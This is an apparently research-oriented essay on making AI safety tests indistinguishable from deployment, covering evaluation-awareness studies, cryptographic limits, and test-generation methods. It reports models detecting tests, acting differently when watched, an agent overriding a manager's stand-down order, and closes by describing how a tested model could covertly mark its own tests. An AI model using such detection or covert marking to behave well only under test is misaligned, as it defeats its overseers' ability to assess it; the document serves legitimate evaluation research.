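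A second model can serve as an independent judge, although it may miss signs of a test that the tested model can detect. Because builders know which transcripts are tests, they can also train a copy of the tested model to label them correctly. This rewards the copy for accurate detection, as GAN training rewards the discriminator. If the copy finds far more tests than the original reported, the original either could not detect them or did not report all it detected. In either case, the builder has a better judge, though the training could still fail to elicit the model's full ability to detect tests.

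Even if current models rarely game tests, the method depends on the model's honesty most when a builder has most reason to doubt it.

### Who is ahead on AI-written text and simulated users

Detectors are currently ahead on ordinary AI-written text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose models a single document and asked whether a human or an AI had written it, with no tools or examples. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents. It was about as good as Pangram 4.1, a commercial AI-text detector.

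The ability has grown with general capability. On a smaller sample, accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Across 61 models, overall detection accuracy had a 0.94 correlation with an index of general capability. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) found that most of the newest models it examined rarely missed AI text or wrongly flagged human text, while older models often did one or the other. These results support the pessimist's premise that more capable models find more differences, at least when nobody has tried to hide them.

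AI prose is useful but far from conclusive evidence of a test, because real users also send AI-written messages. If AI wrote every user message in the tests and 30% of those in deployment, the best discriminator would give an AI-written message a probability of 0.3/(0.3 + 1), or about 0.23, of being real. Detectors can also do worse outside benchmarks. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that detectors set to a 1% false-positive rate on benchmark text exceeded that rate on web text.

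Desai and colleagues also found that models can often identify who wrote a text. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the right company for 98% of texts written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so a test generator may write everything in a recognisable style. Writing the messages by hand may not solve this. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference, even though the reviews had never been public. A well-published safety researcher who writes tests might be similarly recognisable.

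Generators evade detection better when they can train against a known detector. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) trained language models to change their writing style, which substantially reduced the performance of existing detectors. But *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) found that text altered to evade some detectors kept traces of its original style, which a different detector could use to identify it. As in the Arora theorem, a generator could fool one detector without matching the distribution it was imitating.

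The evidence on whether simulated users can be detected depends on the judge. *SWE-Together* (2026) showed four people pairs of coding sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user. They picked the simulated user as the real one in 46% of 312 judgments. The 95% confidence interval, 40.5% to 51.6%, includes 50%, so they may have been guessing. *MIMESIS* (2026) used an automated judge on different conversations. When Claude Opus 5 played the user, the judge's accuracy differed by 42.3 percentage points from the 50% expected from guessing. Passing a human check therefore isn't enough to show that a simulated user is undetectable, though the studies used different simulators and tasks, so they don't show that AI judges are better than people.

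*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) ran the simulator from *SWE-Together* with new coding agents. The simulator follows a script based on a real user's messages, so when an agent departed from the recorded session, the script often had no suitable reply. In 96% of the replays, the simulated user at least once simply accepted the agent's work or told it to continue, a flaw that a person reading one session might overlook. The paper's own simulator, which tracked what the user wanted, made this error in 6% of replays, but in 52% it asked for extra work that the real user had never requested.

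Training against a judge can make simulated users more realistic. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) rewarded a model when a judge found its messages human-like, much as a GAN does. The model did better than those trained with other rewards, although the task remained difficult. In *MIMESIS*, a small model trained to imitate users was harder to detect than Opus 5, with the judge's accuracy 38.7 points from chance. Opus 5 and other frontier models scored higher on explicit style similarity, so copying the obvious features of a user's writing was not enough to avoid detection.

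A more capable assistant is therefore not always a better imitator. Kang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant. In one example, a simulated user had private preferences about where to go, and the other speaker began by asking how the user was. The real person answered the greeting, but the assistant model immediately asked for outdoor seating and COVID-friendly places. A model without assistant training replied much as the person had.

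The best overall balance of accuracy and variety came from having a model without assistant training write several replies and an assistant model choose one without rewriting it. The measures compared these replies statistically with human ones, so they do not show whether a frontier model could tell the two apart.

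## What cryptography shows about weak generators and strong observers

A GAN generator may fool one discriminator and then fail against a newly trained one. Cryptographers have designed generators that should keep fooling even observers with vastly more computing power than the generators have. Test builders would like the same protection, because the next model is usually more capable than the last. But the cryptographers' generators imitate coin flips, which are far simpler than a real coding session.

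### Stretching a short secret

A *pseudorandom generator* is a program that stretches a short random string, called the *seed*, into a longer string that no efficient observer can tell from coin flips. In *How to Generate Cryptographically Strong Sequences of Pseudo-Random Bits*, Blum and Micali (1984) required that someone who knows the program and the output so far, but not the seed, have no feasible way to predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. Andrew Yao proved that a generator passes this *next-bit test* if and only if it passes every efficient statistical test, so a designer who wants to pass them all only has to rule out such prediction.

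Their design needs a one-way function. A common version works like this:

1. Choose a large prime number p and a suitable number g, and publish both.
2. Pick a secret starting number x between 1 and p − 1.
3. Output 1 if x is at most (p − 1)/2, and 0 otherwise.
4. Replace x with the remainder when gˣ is divided by p, and return to step 3.

With p = 11, g = 2 and a secret starting number of 4, x takes the values 4, 5, 10, 1 and 2, and the output is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Real versions use primes hundreds of digits long. Computing the next x is easy, but recovering the previous one means solving the *discrete logarithm problem*, which nobody knows how to do efficiently on ordinary computers. Blum and Micali proved that anyone who could efficiently predict their generator's output could also solve that problem efficiently.

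A cipher shows how unequal the contest between generator and observer can be. A phone can use a secret 128-bit seed as the key for AES, a standard cipher, and encrypt two fixed 128-bit blocks. This produces a 256-bit string in a tiny fraction of a second.

As with the 100-bit seed earlier, an observer with unlimited time has an advantage of almost 1, because it can try all 2¹²⁸ keys.

Now suppose the observer is limited to trying a billion billion keys per second. Trying all of the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys would take about 10 trillion years, and after one year the observer's advantage would be about 10⁻¹³. If the observer became a thousand times faster, ten more bits of seed would cancel the improvement. Cryptographers believe that no practical attack on AES does much better than this search, but they have not proved it.

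So a weak generator can fool a much stronger observer if the assumption holds. The definition in *Pseudorandom Generators* (Goldreich, 2008) requires a generator, once fixed, to fool every polynomial-time observer, including one whose running time is the cube of the generator's own.

### Generators that need more time than their observers

Another kind of pseudorandom generator uses more computation than its observer. Nisan and Wigderson, in *Hardness vs. Randomness*, use one to remove the coin flips from programs. Their method runs the program on the generator's output for every possible seed and takes the majority answer. The program is the observer, and its size is known in advance, so the generator can be slower than the program. They allow it time exponential in the length of its seed, which could be on the order of a million steps for a 20-bit seed.

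Their generator produces each output bit by applying a hard function to a different selection of the seed's bits, and any two selections overlap only slightly. This requires a weaker assumption than the existence of one-way functions. For some very simple observers, circuits with a fixed number of layers, it requires no unproven assumption.

A test builder is in a similar position when it uses a day of computing time to make a file that the tested model will read in seconds. The extra computation may well make the file more convincing. But this kind of generator is guaranteed to fool only observers up to a set size, and an observer with enough time to try every seed would detect it, so it gives no assurance about a later, larger model.

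### What test builders lack

The cipher example depends on a secret seed, an assumption that the cipher is hard to break, and a simple target in which every 256-bit string is equally likely. Test builders also have secrets, but they have no comparable hardness assumption, and nobody can describe real use as exactly.

Blum and Micali point out that their generator stays secure when the program is public, as long as the seed is secret. Tests fall well short of this. A builder can keep secret which cases are tests, and often the codebases and scripts behind them. But Petri is open source, and a model that has seen its code or old transcripts might recognise the style of a new test without knowing any of the random choices behind it. Changing the seed of a good cipher changes the whole output, whereas a language model can write in much the same style whatever random numbers it uses.

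Test builders also can't show that detecting a test would require solving a problem that people have long failed to solve. Breaking the discrete logarithm generator would be a mathematical breakthrough, but a model may be able to spot a test just by noticing that every file in a repository has the same timestamp. It is risky to assume that no model will notice such things, because Desai and colleagues found that more capable models are better at detecting AI-written text.

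Without a hardness assumption, a builder can only test the generator against the judges available, which gives much weaker evidence. Programmers have long produced random-looking numbers by multiplying the last number by a constant, adding another constant and taking the remainder after division by a third. The numbers look well mixed when the constants are well chosen, but Blum and Micali report a proof by Plumstead that an observer can work out the sequence even when all three constants are secret. Goldreich warns that a generator that passes some statistical tests may fail a new one. Likewise, an AI with a high realism win rate against current judges may still be detected by a new judge.

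The largest obstacle may be that nobody can write down the probability of every possible coding session. A builder has only a sample of past sessions, and the way people use AI changes from month to month. This makes it difficult to write an efficient program that turns coin flips into natural cases. A builder who had such a program could safely run it on a pseudorandom generator, because Goldreich proves that an efficient program behaves almost identically on pseudorandom bits and real coin flips.

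### Imitating a source nobody can describe

In *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2008) proved that a program called a simulator can imitate a source well enough to fool every observer up to a given size, even if the source is too complicated for any efficient program to reproduce exactly. However, the simulator may have to be larger than those observers.

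Here size means the number of elementary logical operations in a circuit. Suppose the source produces n-bit strings, and no string is more than 2ᵏ times as likely as it would be under coin flips. Then for every observer size S and every tolerance δ, there is a simulator that no observer of size S can distinguish from the source with an advantage above δ. The simulator's size is S times a polynomial in 1/δ and 2ᵏ.

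One of their proofs uses boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many weak rules into a strong one. A simplified version shows where the extra size comes from:

1. Start with a crude rule for how common each string should be, for instance one that treats all strings alike.
2. Look for an observer of size S whose average verdict under the rule differs from its average verdict under the source by more than ε.
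3. If there is one, adjust the rule with a copy of that observer, so that strings it finds too common become rarer and strings it finds too rare become more common.
4. Repeat until no observer of size S finds a difference.

Each adjustment reduces the rule's average squared error by at least ε². The error starts at no more than 1, so there can be at most 1/ε² adjustments, or 400 for an ε of 0.05. The finished rule may contain hundreds of observers, so it can be larger than any one of them. To produce samples, the simulator draws random strings and keeps each with the probability the rule assigns it. Because it discards most of its draws, small errors matter more, and ε has to be δ/2ᵏ.

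The procedure resembles a test builder correcting its tests against one judge after another. It gives some support to the optimists, since the number of corrections has a limit that doesn't depend on how complicated the source is. But the theorem only proves that a suitable simulator exists. To follow the steps in practice, a builder would have to find any observer that succeeds and measure its verdicts accurately on the real source. A builder has a limited sample of natural cases and may not yet have access to the observer that matters.

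The factor 2ᵏ is also a serious problem for text. There are about 2¹⁵⁶¹ possible texts of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000. If the most common natural text has a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, then k is 1,061 and 2ᵏ is about 10³¹⁹, so the theorem would permit a simulator far too large to build.

A builder could instead start from a language model, because the general theorem allows starting points other than coin flips. The computation needed then depends on how much more likely a natural case can be in deployment than in the model's output. If the ratio is never more than 10, a tolerance of 0.05 requires an ε of 0.005, which limits the number of rounds to 40,000, and the simulator discards about nine drafts in ten. But small errors multiply over a long text. If each of 1,000 words is 1% more likely in deployment than under the model, the ratio for the whole text is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000,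 and the limit rises to more than 170 billion rounds. These are worst-case figures, and a builder might need far fewer rounds, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Whether the simulator has to be larger

Trevisan and colleagues show that no simulator of fixed size can fool all larger observers on every source. Suppose a source outputs a random n-bit string followed by a check bit computed from it. For some choices of the function that computes the check bit, no circuit of size S gets the bit right more than 55% of the time, but a circuit roughly n times larger always gets it right. A simulator of size S will therefore get at least 45% of its check bits wrong, and the larger observer can catch it by recomputing them.

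A test generator has this problem when it invents the output of a program it can't run. If it makes up the result of sorting a long list, a more capable model may notice two entries out of order. The builder can easily fix this by running the real sorting program.

Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, avoid the limit on size by fixing the source first and letting the simulator's size depend on it. In the check-bit example, someone learns the simulator's size first and then picks a function just too hard for the simulator. Dwork and Tankala's sources also consist of a random string and a bit that depends on it. They prove that for every such source there is some size s at which a simulator no larger than s can imitate the source so well that no observer of size up to s¹⁰⁰ can tell them apart with an advantage above 0.1.

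Roughly, the proof starts with a simulator of size s, and if some observer of size s¹⁰⁰ can detect it, adds that observer to the simulator, which increases s. Each addition reduces the error by at least a fixed amount, so this can happen only a limited number of times before the simulator reaches a size at which no observer in the permitted range can detect it.

In principle, a simulator can fool much larger observers even on a source that it can't reproduce. This weakens any claim that a stronger observer must always detect the simulator. But the size s at which this happens may be impractically large, since for strings of n bits, the proof guarantees only that s is at most n to the power 10³⁰⁰. An advantage of 0.1 would also let an observer that can combine evidence across cases identify the generator after a few hundred independent cases.

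### Sources that are easier to judge than to imitate

Computer scientists have also asked whether judging is easier than producing when both have to be learned from examples. Michael Kearns and colleagues defined learning a source of strings as finding either a *generator*, which produces similar strings, or an *evaluator*, which computes how likely the source is to produce a given string. They gave an example in which a learner can efficiently find a generator but not an evaluator. Naor showed in *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* that for some other sources, a learner can efficiently find an evaluator but cannot feasibly find a generator that comes close to the source.

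Digital signatures illustrate how something can be easy to check but hard to fake. A software project signs each release with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A forger can copy old releases, but can't produce a new one that passes the check. A test that needs a new signed release from a well-known project would be hard to fake for the same reason, though its builder could ask the project to sign one.

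*Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* (Xiao, 2010) shows that if learning to classify examples is hard for some class of concepts, then learning to create examples is hard for another, possibly richer, class. Because the result links different classes, it doesn't settle which task is harder for any particular source.

None of these results implies that judging is always easier than imitating. Which is easier depends on the source, and nobody has proved the answer for the work that people give to AI models. The best evidence is experimental. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.6 could usually spot its own tests, which suggests that agent transcripts are currently easier to judge than to imitate.

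### When the natural source is a known program

The prospects are better if the builder has the program that produces the natural cases. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* shows this for neural networks. Suppose a known network produces the real data, say images, from random numbers. The proof replaces those random numbers with the output of a pseudorandom generator in which each output bit depends on only a small, fixed number of seed bits. The combined generator is barely deeper than the original network, yet no polynomial-size discriminator network has more than a negligible advantage in telling its images from real ones, provided that small changes to an image don't change the discriminator's output too sharply.

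The generator's output is still far from the real data in *Wasserstein distance*, which is roughly how far the generated images would have to move, on average, to become the real data. A seed of m bits can produce at most 2ᵐ different images, and the theorem covers data too varied for any 2ᵐ images to represent well. The result depends on the unproven assumption that pseudorandom generators this simple exist. In an accompanying experiment, a neural network trained by standard methods could not distinguish the output of one candidate pseudorandom generator from random bits.

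A test builder could accept that distance. Running the tested model on a case and scoring its behaviour is an efficient procedure, so it counts as one of the observers. If no efficient observer has an advantage above 0.01, the rate of misbehaviour in tests can differ from the rate in deployment by at most one percentage point, so the tests don't have to cover everything that happens in deployment to give an accurate rate. That margin is too coarse for rare failures, though, because a model that misbehaves once in a thousand real cases might never do so in the tests.

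The paper also explains why nobody should expect an unconditional proof that a generator works. Proving unconditionally that an explicit generator fools even shallow networks of modest size would resolve long-standing open questions in complexity theory. Proving that a test fools a frontier model would presumably be even harder.

### Hiding a mark in a model's own text

A language model is a known program too, at least to the company that runs it. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampler uses random numbers to choose one. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) replaces some of those random numbers with pseudorandom ones that depend on a secret key. Someone with the key can later recognise the text, but nobody else can feasibly tell that anything has changed.

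Suppose the model gives "large" and "big" a probability of one half each. The sampler uses the key to compute a number between 0 and 1, and writes "large" if the number is below 0.5. A person with the key can recompute the number and check the word against it. Over 40 such choices, a watermarked text agrees every time, while a text written without the key has about a one in a trillion chance of doing so. To an observer without the key, the numbers look random, so the words appear with their usual frequencies.

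If the numbers depended only on the key, the model would make the same choices each time it received the same prompt, and an observer could notice. The scheme avoids this as follows:

1. The model writes the beginning of its response with ordinary random numbers.
2. The program adds up how surprising the text is so far. A token with probability ½ adds one bit, a token with probability ¼ adds two bits, and a certain token adds nothing.
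3. When the total is so high that the same beginning is very unlikely to occur again, the program combines that beginning with the key to compute the numbers for the rest.
4. To detect the watermark, someone with the key tries each place where the beginning might have ended and checks whether the following text agrees with the key.

Christ and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, no efficient observer can detect their watermark without the key, even after sending the model many prompts of its choice. A more capable observer gains essentially nothing unless it can break the underlying cryptography. Related methods can hide backdoors in neural networks.

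The scheme needs exact access to the model's probabilities and enough randomness in the response. If a prompt has only one possible answer, that answer can't carry a mark because any change would be visible. Christ and colleagues contrast this with *steganography*, the hiding of messages in ordinary communication. In steganography, the sender can usually draw samples from the channel but doesn't know their probabilities, so it can't tell when enough randomness has built up. Most schemes therefore rely on assumptions about the channel. A test builder with a folder of real sessions is in the same position, with samples but not their probabilities.

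Watermarks could help in tests where one AI model gives instructions to another, because the instructions in real use are also written by a model. A test builder could have the same instructing model respond to the same kinds of prompts and watermark the results. Developers could then find the test transcripts and keep them out of training data. A visible label would also let them do this, but the tested model could read it.

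However, only the watermark itself is undetectable. If the builder tells the instructing model to set up a temptation that rarely occurs in deployment, the situation may still reveal that it is a test. A leaked key would also expose every test that carries the watermark.

### What test builders can borrow

Cryptography can fully protect the timing of tests. The random order that defeats pooling can come from pseudorandom bits generated from a secret seed. Because these bits pass the next-bit test, a model couldn't do better than guess whether the next case will be a test, even if it knew which earlier cases were tests. Once the model reads the case, its contents may still reveal whether it is a test.

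A builder can use real programs for the test's contents wherever they exist. A real compiler run on real code produces real error messages, so there is nothing to detect in the messages themselves. The builder can then add up the risk from the parts it has to invent. Suppose it turns a natural case into a test by replacing three parts, one at a time. If no observer in some class can detect any single replacement with an advantage above 0.01, none can detect all three together with an advantage above 0.03. Cryptographers call this a *hybrid argument*. It favours tests with as little invented content as possible, and it works for any class of observers, including a particular list of AI models.

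Cryptography offers no such bound for the invented parts of a test, such as a user who changes their mind or a server that fails halfway through a task. Nobody has a program that produces these events as they occur in deployment, and recognising a bad imitation doesn't require solving a hard problem. A builder can only measure what particular models detect in those parts.

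## When the tested model is stronger than the test generator

A test generator that is generally less capable than the tested model can still use more computation for each decision and have information that the tested model lacks.

Suppose Claude Sonnet 4.6 is writing a test for the more capable Opus 4.8 and has to invent the log of a failed database update. Opus 4.8 may be better at judging what such a log looks like. But Sonnet 4.6 can draft the log, get criticism and rewrite it many times, while Opus 4.8 reads it once in the middle of a task. Sonnet 4.6 also has the plan for the rest of the test. If a password in the log is meant to tempt Opus 4.8 ten turns later, Sonnet 4.6 can hide it among more ordinary details.

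The tested model also has private information. If its developer trained it inside a particular coding program, it may have learned the exact form of that program's instructions and error messages, which an outside generator has to guess. A single flaw can also be enough for the model to recognize a test. If each message independently has a 5% chance of containing a noticeable flaw, only about 21% of 30-message tests will have none. For 90% of tests to have none, the chance per message would have to fall to about 0.35%.

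### How detection changes with capability

According to *EvalDetectBench*, Needham and colleagues were the first to measure this ability systematically, in *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025). They asked nine frontier models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The highest AUC (0.5 means guessing) was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agentic transcripts, in which a model uses tools over many steps.

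In *Evaluation awareness scales predictably in open-weights large language models* (2025), Chaudhary and colleagues studied open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. According to *EvalDetectBench*, they found that the signal that probes can recover from a model's activations scales predictably across four model families. This finding is evidence about the information inside a model, which the model may or may not use.

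*EvalDetectBench* covers 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from deployment. After each transcript, the judge answered up to five questions, such as whether the interaction arose from a genuine need. The transcript's suspicion score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Because models respond differently to the same wording, the researchers used a fifth of the transcripts to pick the best combination for each model from a list of 20 questions.

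The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model companies scored highest. Anthropic's models rose from 0.76 for Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Opus 4.6, OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83, and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87. The four open-weight models fell between 0.78 and 0.81. By the formula given earlier, an AUC of 0.89 means the total variation distance between these tests and these deployment transcripts is at least 0.53.

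The size of the trend is uncertain. Haiku is Anthropic's small model and Opus its large one, so the rise across Anthropic's models could reflect size as well as release date. Using one fixed set of questions for every model lowered some AUCs by up to 0.08, which is more than the whole rise for OpenAI. Chats also make up 76% of the test transcripts but 56% of the deployment transcripts, so a judge could reach an AUC of 0.60 just by calling every chat a test. Still, these problems don't readily explain why newer models did better at all three companies.

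Models can learn to recognize tests without being taught to directly. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) observe that models appear to become more aware of their situation as they become more capable. *EvalDetectBench* cites their finding that, during training that targeted only its capabilities, OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how it was being tested.

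OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes the same trend in its own models. According to Infobae's summary, each generation detects tests better because more powerful models more easily notice inconsistent tool outputs, synthetic data, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a certain behaviour, so an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi cites an OpenAI system card in which GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

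*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study OpenAI draws on, compared six models in a safety test and in roughly matched coding work from real use. Infobae reports that the models voiced suspicion that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts and 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. The gap between the two rates is therefore at least 33.5 percentage points for every model, and this is the minimum advantage in telling the test from real use based on stated suspicion alone.

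Rates of stated suspicion are hard to combine into a trend across studies. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 called out its evaluators or refused to answer about 13% of the time, much more than earlier models. *EvalDetectBench* cites the same model's system card for a rise in stated awareness from 20% to 80% during training. These figures must come from different tests or different ways of counting.

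### Using the tested model as a critic

Ahlqvist and colleagues call their method of improving drafts with the tested model's criticism *critique refinement*. It produces each message or tool result as follows:

1. The generator writes four drafts.
2. For each draft, a copy of the tested model reads the transcript so far and explains what would make the draft look more like deployment.
3. The generator rewrites the draft.
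4. Another copy of the tested model compares the old and new versions and keeps the more realistic one.
5. Steps 2 to 4 run a second time.
6. Copies of the tested model compare the four surviving drafts in a knock-out tournament, and the winner goes into the test.

The 4 first drafts, 8 critiques, 8 rewrites and 11 comparisons add up to 31 model calls, where the standard method makes one. A test with 30 messages can therefore take 930 calls.

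Ahlqvist and colleagues used Sonnet 4.6 as the generator in their main experiment. They had earlier used the more capable Opus 4.7 with a different procedure, which refined a single draft over 11 rounds and kept the version that a copy of the tested model rated most likely to come from deployment. The table gives the realism win rate, which is the share of pairs in which the judge mistook the test for the real transcript. The last column shows how much of the distance to 50% the method covered.

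| Test generator | Tested model and judge | Standard method | With refinement | Distance to 50% covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 25% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 40% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 10% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 10% |
| Opus 4.7 | Haiku 4.5 | 66% | 83% | already above 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 35% | 61% |
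| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 3% | 11% | 17% |

Refinement raised the win rate in every row, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still recognised more than nine tests in ten. The win rate with Opus 4.8 as the tested model was lower after refinement than the rate with Sonnet 4.6 before it. On this measure, the difference between these two models was larger than the gain from the additional calls.

A more capable generator helped surprisingly little under the standard method. Against Sonnet 4.6, tests by the stronger Opus 4.7 won 12% of comparisons, while tests by Sonnet 4.6 itself won 10%.

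The rise from 66% to 83% in the Haiku 4.5 row is a move away from 50%, although it looks like a success. As with the judges who preferred a GPT model to real people, this means the refined tests are easier to tell from deployment by whatever features Haiku used. They may still work as tests of Haiku, which seems to find them more convincing than real use, but they might not convince a better judge.

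In the tests written by Opus 4.7, stated suspicion fell from 24% to 2% for Haiku 4.5, from 13% to 2% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 19% to under 1% for Opus 4.7 itself. But when asked to choose, Opus 4.7 could still pick out 89% of the refined tests.

The tested model, judge, critic and selector all change together from row to row. Opus 4.8's low win rate might mean that it is a better judge than Sonnet 4.6. Its own replies, which are part of every transcript, might also make its tests look less natural.

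*EvalDetectBench* shows that such an effect is real. Six models each judged about 50 deployment transcripts from each of the six, and all of them rated those from Opus 4.5 the most natural. Which model was in the transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, although all the transcripts came from real use. Test builders could separate the two explanations in the same way, by showing one fixed set of tests to several judges.

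### How the computation is spent

Ahlqvist and colleagues also varied the method for Sonnet 4.6 on 50 scenarios. Sixteen rounds of criticism on a single draft raised the win rate from 9% to 34%, while writing up to eight drafts and choosing the best, with no criticism, barely helped. Their explanation is that each round can remove a flaw the critic has just pointed out, so corrections accumulate. New drafts from the same generator tend to repeat the same patterns.

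They then compared refinement with making more attempts. They let the generator run for 235 turns instead of 30 and rewind the conversation to try a different approach. This cost roughly as much as refinement and typically produced five to nine versions of each test.

For Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic version won 18% of comparisons and the refined test won 28%. For Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the most realistic version did not do measurably better than the standard method.

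Ahlqvist and colleagues chose the best version using half of the comparison transcripts and scored it on the other half. If they had used the same transcripts for both, the result for Sonnet 4.6 would have been 26% instead of 18%, because a version can win partly through luck. For the same reason, a builder who generates many tests and reports the best win rate will overstate realism.

More attempts found more misbehaviour. If current models rarely game tests, as Ahlqvist and colleagues believe, an examiner looking for bad behaviour may do better with 235 ordinary turns than with 30 refined ones. Refining turns is more useful when the examiner suspects that the model is changing its behaviour because it is being tested.

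### Running the model in its real software

A coding model normally runs inside a *harness*, a program that supplies its instructions and tools and passes on its commands. Petri's standard method has to imitate the harness. Ahlqvist and colleagues instead run the tested model inside the real harness, such as Claude Code for Anthropic's models or Codex CLI for OpenAI's. Their system, DISH (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness), intercepts the traffic between the harness and the model, so the builder still controls what the model reads.

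DISH takes away part of the tested model's private information, because familiar instructions and reminders appear in their real form. On 12 coding scenarios and a reworded version of each, it raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were only one or two percentage points and could be due to chance. Adding four rounds of refinement gave the highest win rate for every model, including 9% for GPT-5.5.

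Many of these scenarios gave the model a chance to copy itself elsewhere or sabotage a competitor, and such chances are rare in deployment. To see how much of the gap came from the simulation alone, Ahlqvist and colleagues took the first message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions and had the generator simulate the rest. The judge then compared each simulation with the original session, which had the same task.

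Refinement raised the win rate by 11 to 26 points in this experiment, but neither method alone brought it to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. Those models could still tell more than 80% of the simulations from the originals, even though the tasks were not suspicious. Combining the methods did not reliably improve on the better of the two.

In a similar experiment by Souly and colleagues, models including the older Opus 4.5 had performed close to chance. The difference between the two experiments' results is consistent with OpenAI's warning that a simulation good enough for one generation of models can be inadequate for the next. It does not measure progress in detection, however, because the experiments used different sessions and simulators.

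### A filter and human editing

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) is designed to improve realism with far fewer model calls. An AI classifier reads each message or tool result before the tested model sees it, and sends anything too implausible back to the generator to be rewritten. The classifier has to leave some odd features alone because the test depends on them. For instance, a test of whether a model abuses unusual authority has to give the model that authority.

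People also edited the scenario descriptions by hand. They added specific names, places and background so that the generator had less to invent. They removed explicit mentions of the lack of oversight, and they moved temptations later in the conversation.

Among Claude models, the filter reduced stated awareness by a median of 37.2%, the edited scenarios by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%. The combined reduction is close to the roughly 51% expected if the two worked independently, so they seem to remove mostly different clues. Anthropic expected unstated awareness to fall as well but had no concrete evidence of how much. Opus 4.7 stopped voicing suspicion but could still spot the tests, so a drop in stated awareness may not mean a similar drop in unstated awareness.

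The filter stops once a message is plausible enough, whereas critique refinement keeps searching for improvements. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran the filter with the tested model as its classifier, which makes the comparison fairer. In their coding scenarios, the filter never raised GPT-5.5's win rate above 1%.

As a side effect of the more realistic tests in Petri 2.0, several models took less drastic action on their own initiative. Judging from the transcripts, some seemed to have missed or ignored the temptation. An examiner who saw only the scores might mistake this for better behaviour.

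### When realism changes the test

Critique refinement can push a test away from its purpose, because the easiest way to make a suspicious scene realistic is to remove what makes it suspicious. Ahlqvist and colleagues had AI judges score, from 0 to 1, how closely each test followed its scenario description. When GPT-5.5 was both the tested model and the critic, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.73; the drop was smaller for the other three models.

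To find the cause, the researchers replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time, on ten scenarios that had drifted badly. The score recovered only when Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques. GPT-5.5 often supplied a finished rewrite for the generator to paste in, but forbidding this didn't help, so the problem was the content of its advice. Opus 4.8 mentioned the purpose of the test far more often than GPT-5.5 did. It also refused more often to comment on high-stakes scenes, which protected the test but made it somewhat less realistic.

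Realism still improved in the scenarios that stayed close to their descriptions, so drift does not explain the whole gain. But even in those scenarios, the refined versions put less pressure on the model, led up to the temptation more slowly and ran longer.

One scenario put the model in charge of monitoring emissions at a power station. In the standard version, GPT-5.5 found that the plant was reporting false readings and alerted the regulator. It refused one manager's order to cancel the alert, stood down when a more senior manager told it to, and then sent a second alert on learning that a false report was due in an hour. In the refined version, no emission limit had been exceeded, no false report was imminent, and a manager was available. GPT-5.5 raised one alert through the approved channel and referred the remaining question to management.

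The second result does not show that GPT-5.5 behaves more cautiously when a test looks real, because the model never encountered the situation that had led it to act. A more realistic version can also draw out harmful behavior that the standard version did not. In another scenario, the model worked as the shopping assistant of an illegal drug market. The standard version made this explicit, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. The refined version read like ordinary online retail, and Sonnet 4.6 searched for sellers and ranked them before catching itself a turn later. It may have been less suspicious of a test, or slower to see that the request was harmful.

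Overall, misbehaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and fell for GPT-5.5. To attribute such a change to realism, an examiner would have to keep the request and the pressure the same and make only the surroundings more realistic.

### A model that helps to build its own test

In critique refinement, copies of the tested model make 19 of the 31 calls used to produce each message, which gives a dishonest model many chances to put a mark in its tests. The mark could be invisible to a human reader.

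Suppose the copies choose among four drafts of each message and always favour those whose first sentence has an even number of words. About half of all drafts have this property by chance, so at least one of the four will have it 15 times out of 16. Ten messages in a row would then all have it in about 52% of tests and in 0.1% of natural cases. A model that knew the rule could use it to detect tests even if each message was a perfect imitation of a real one.

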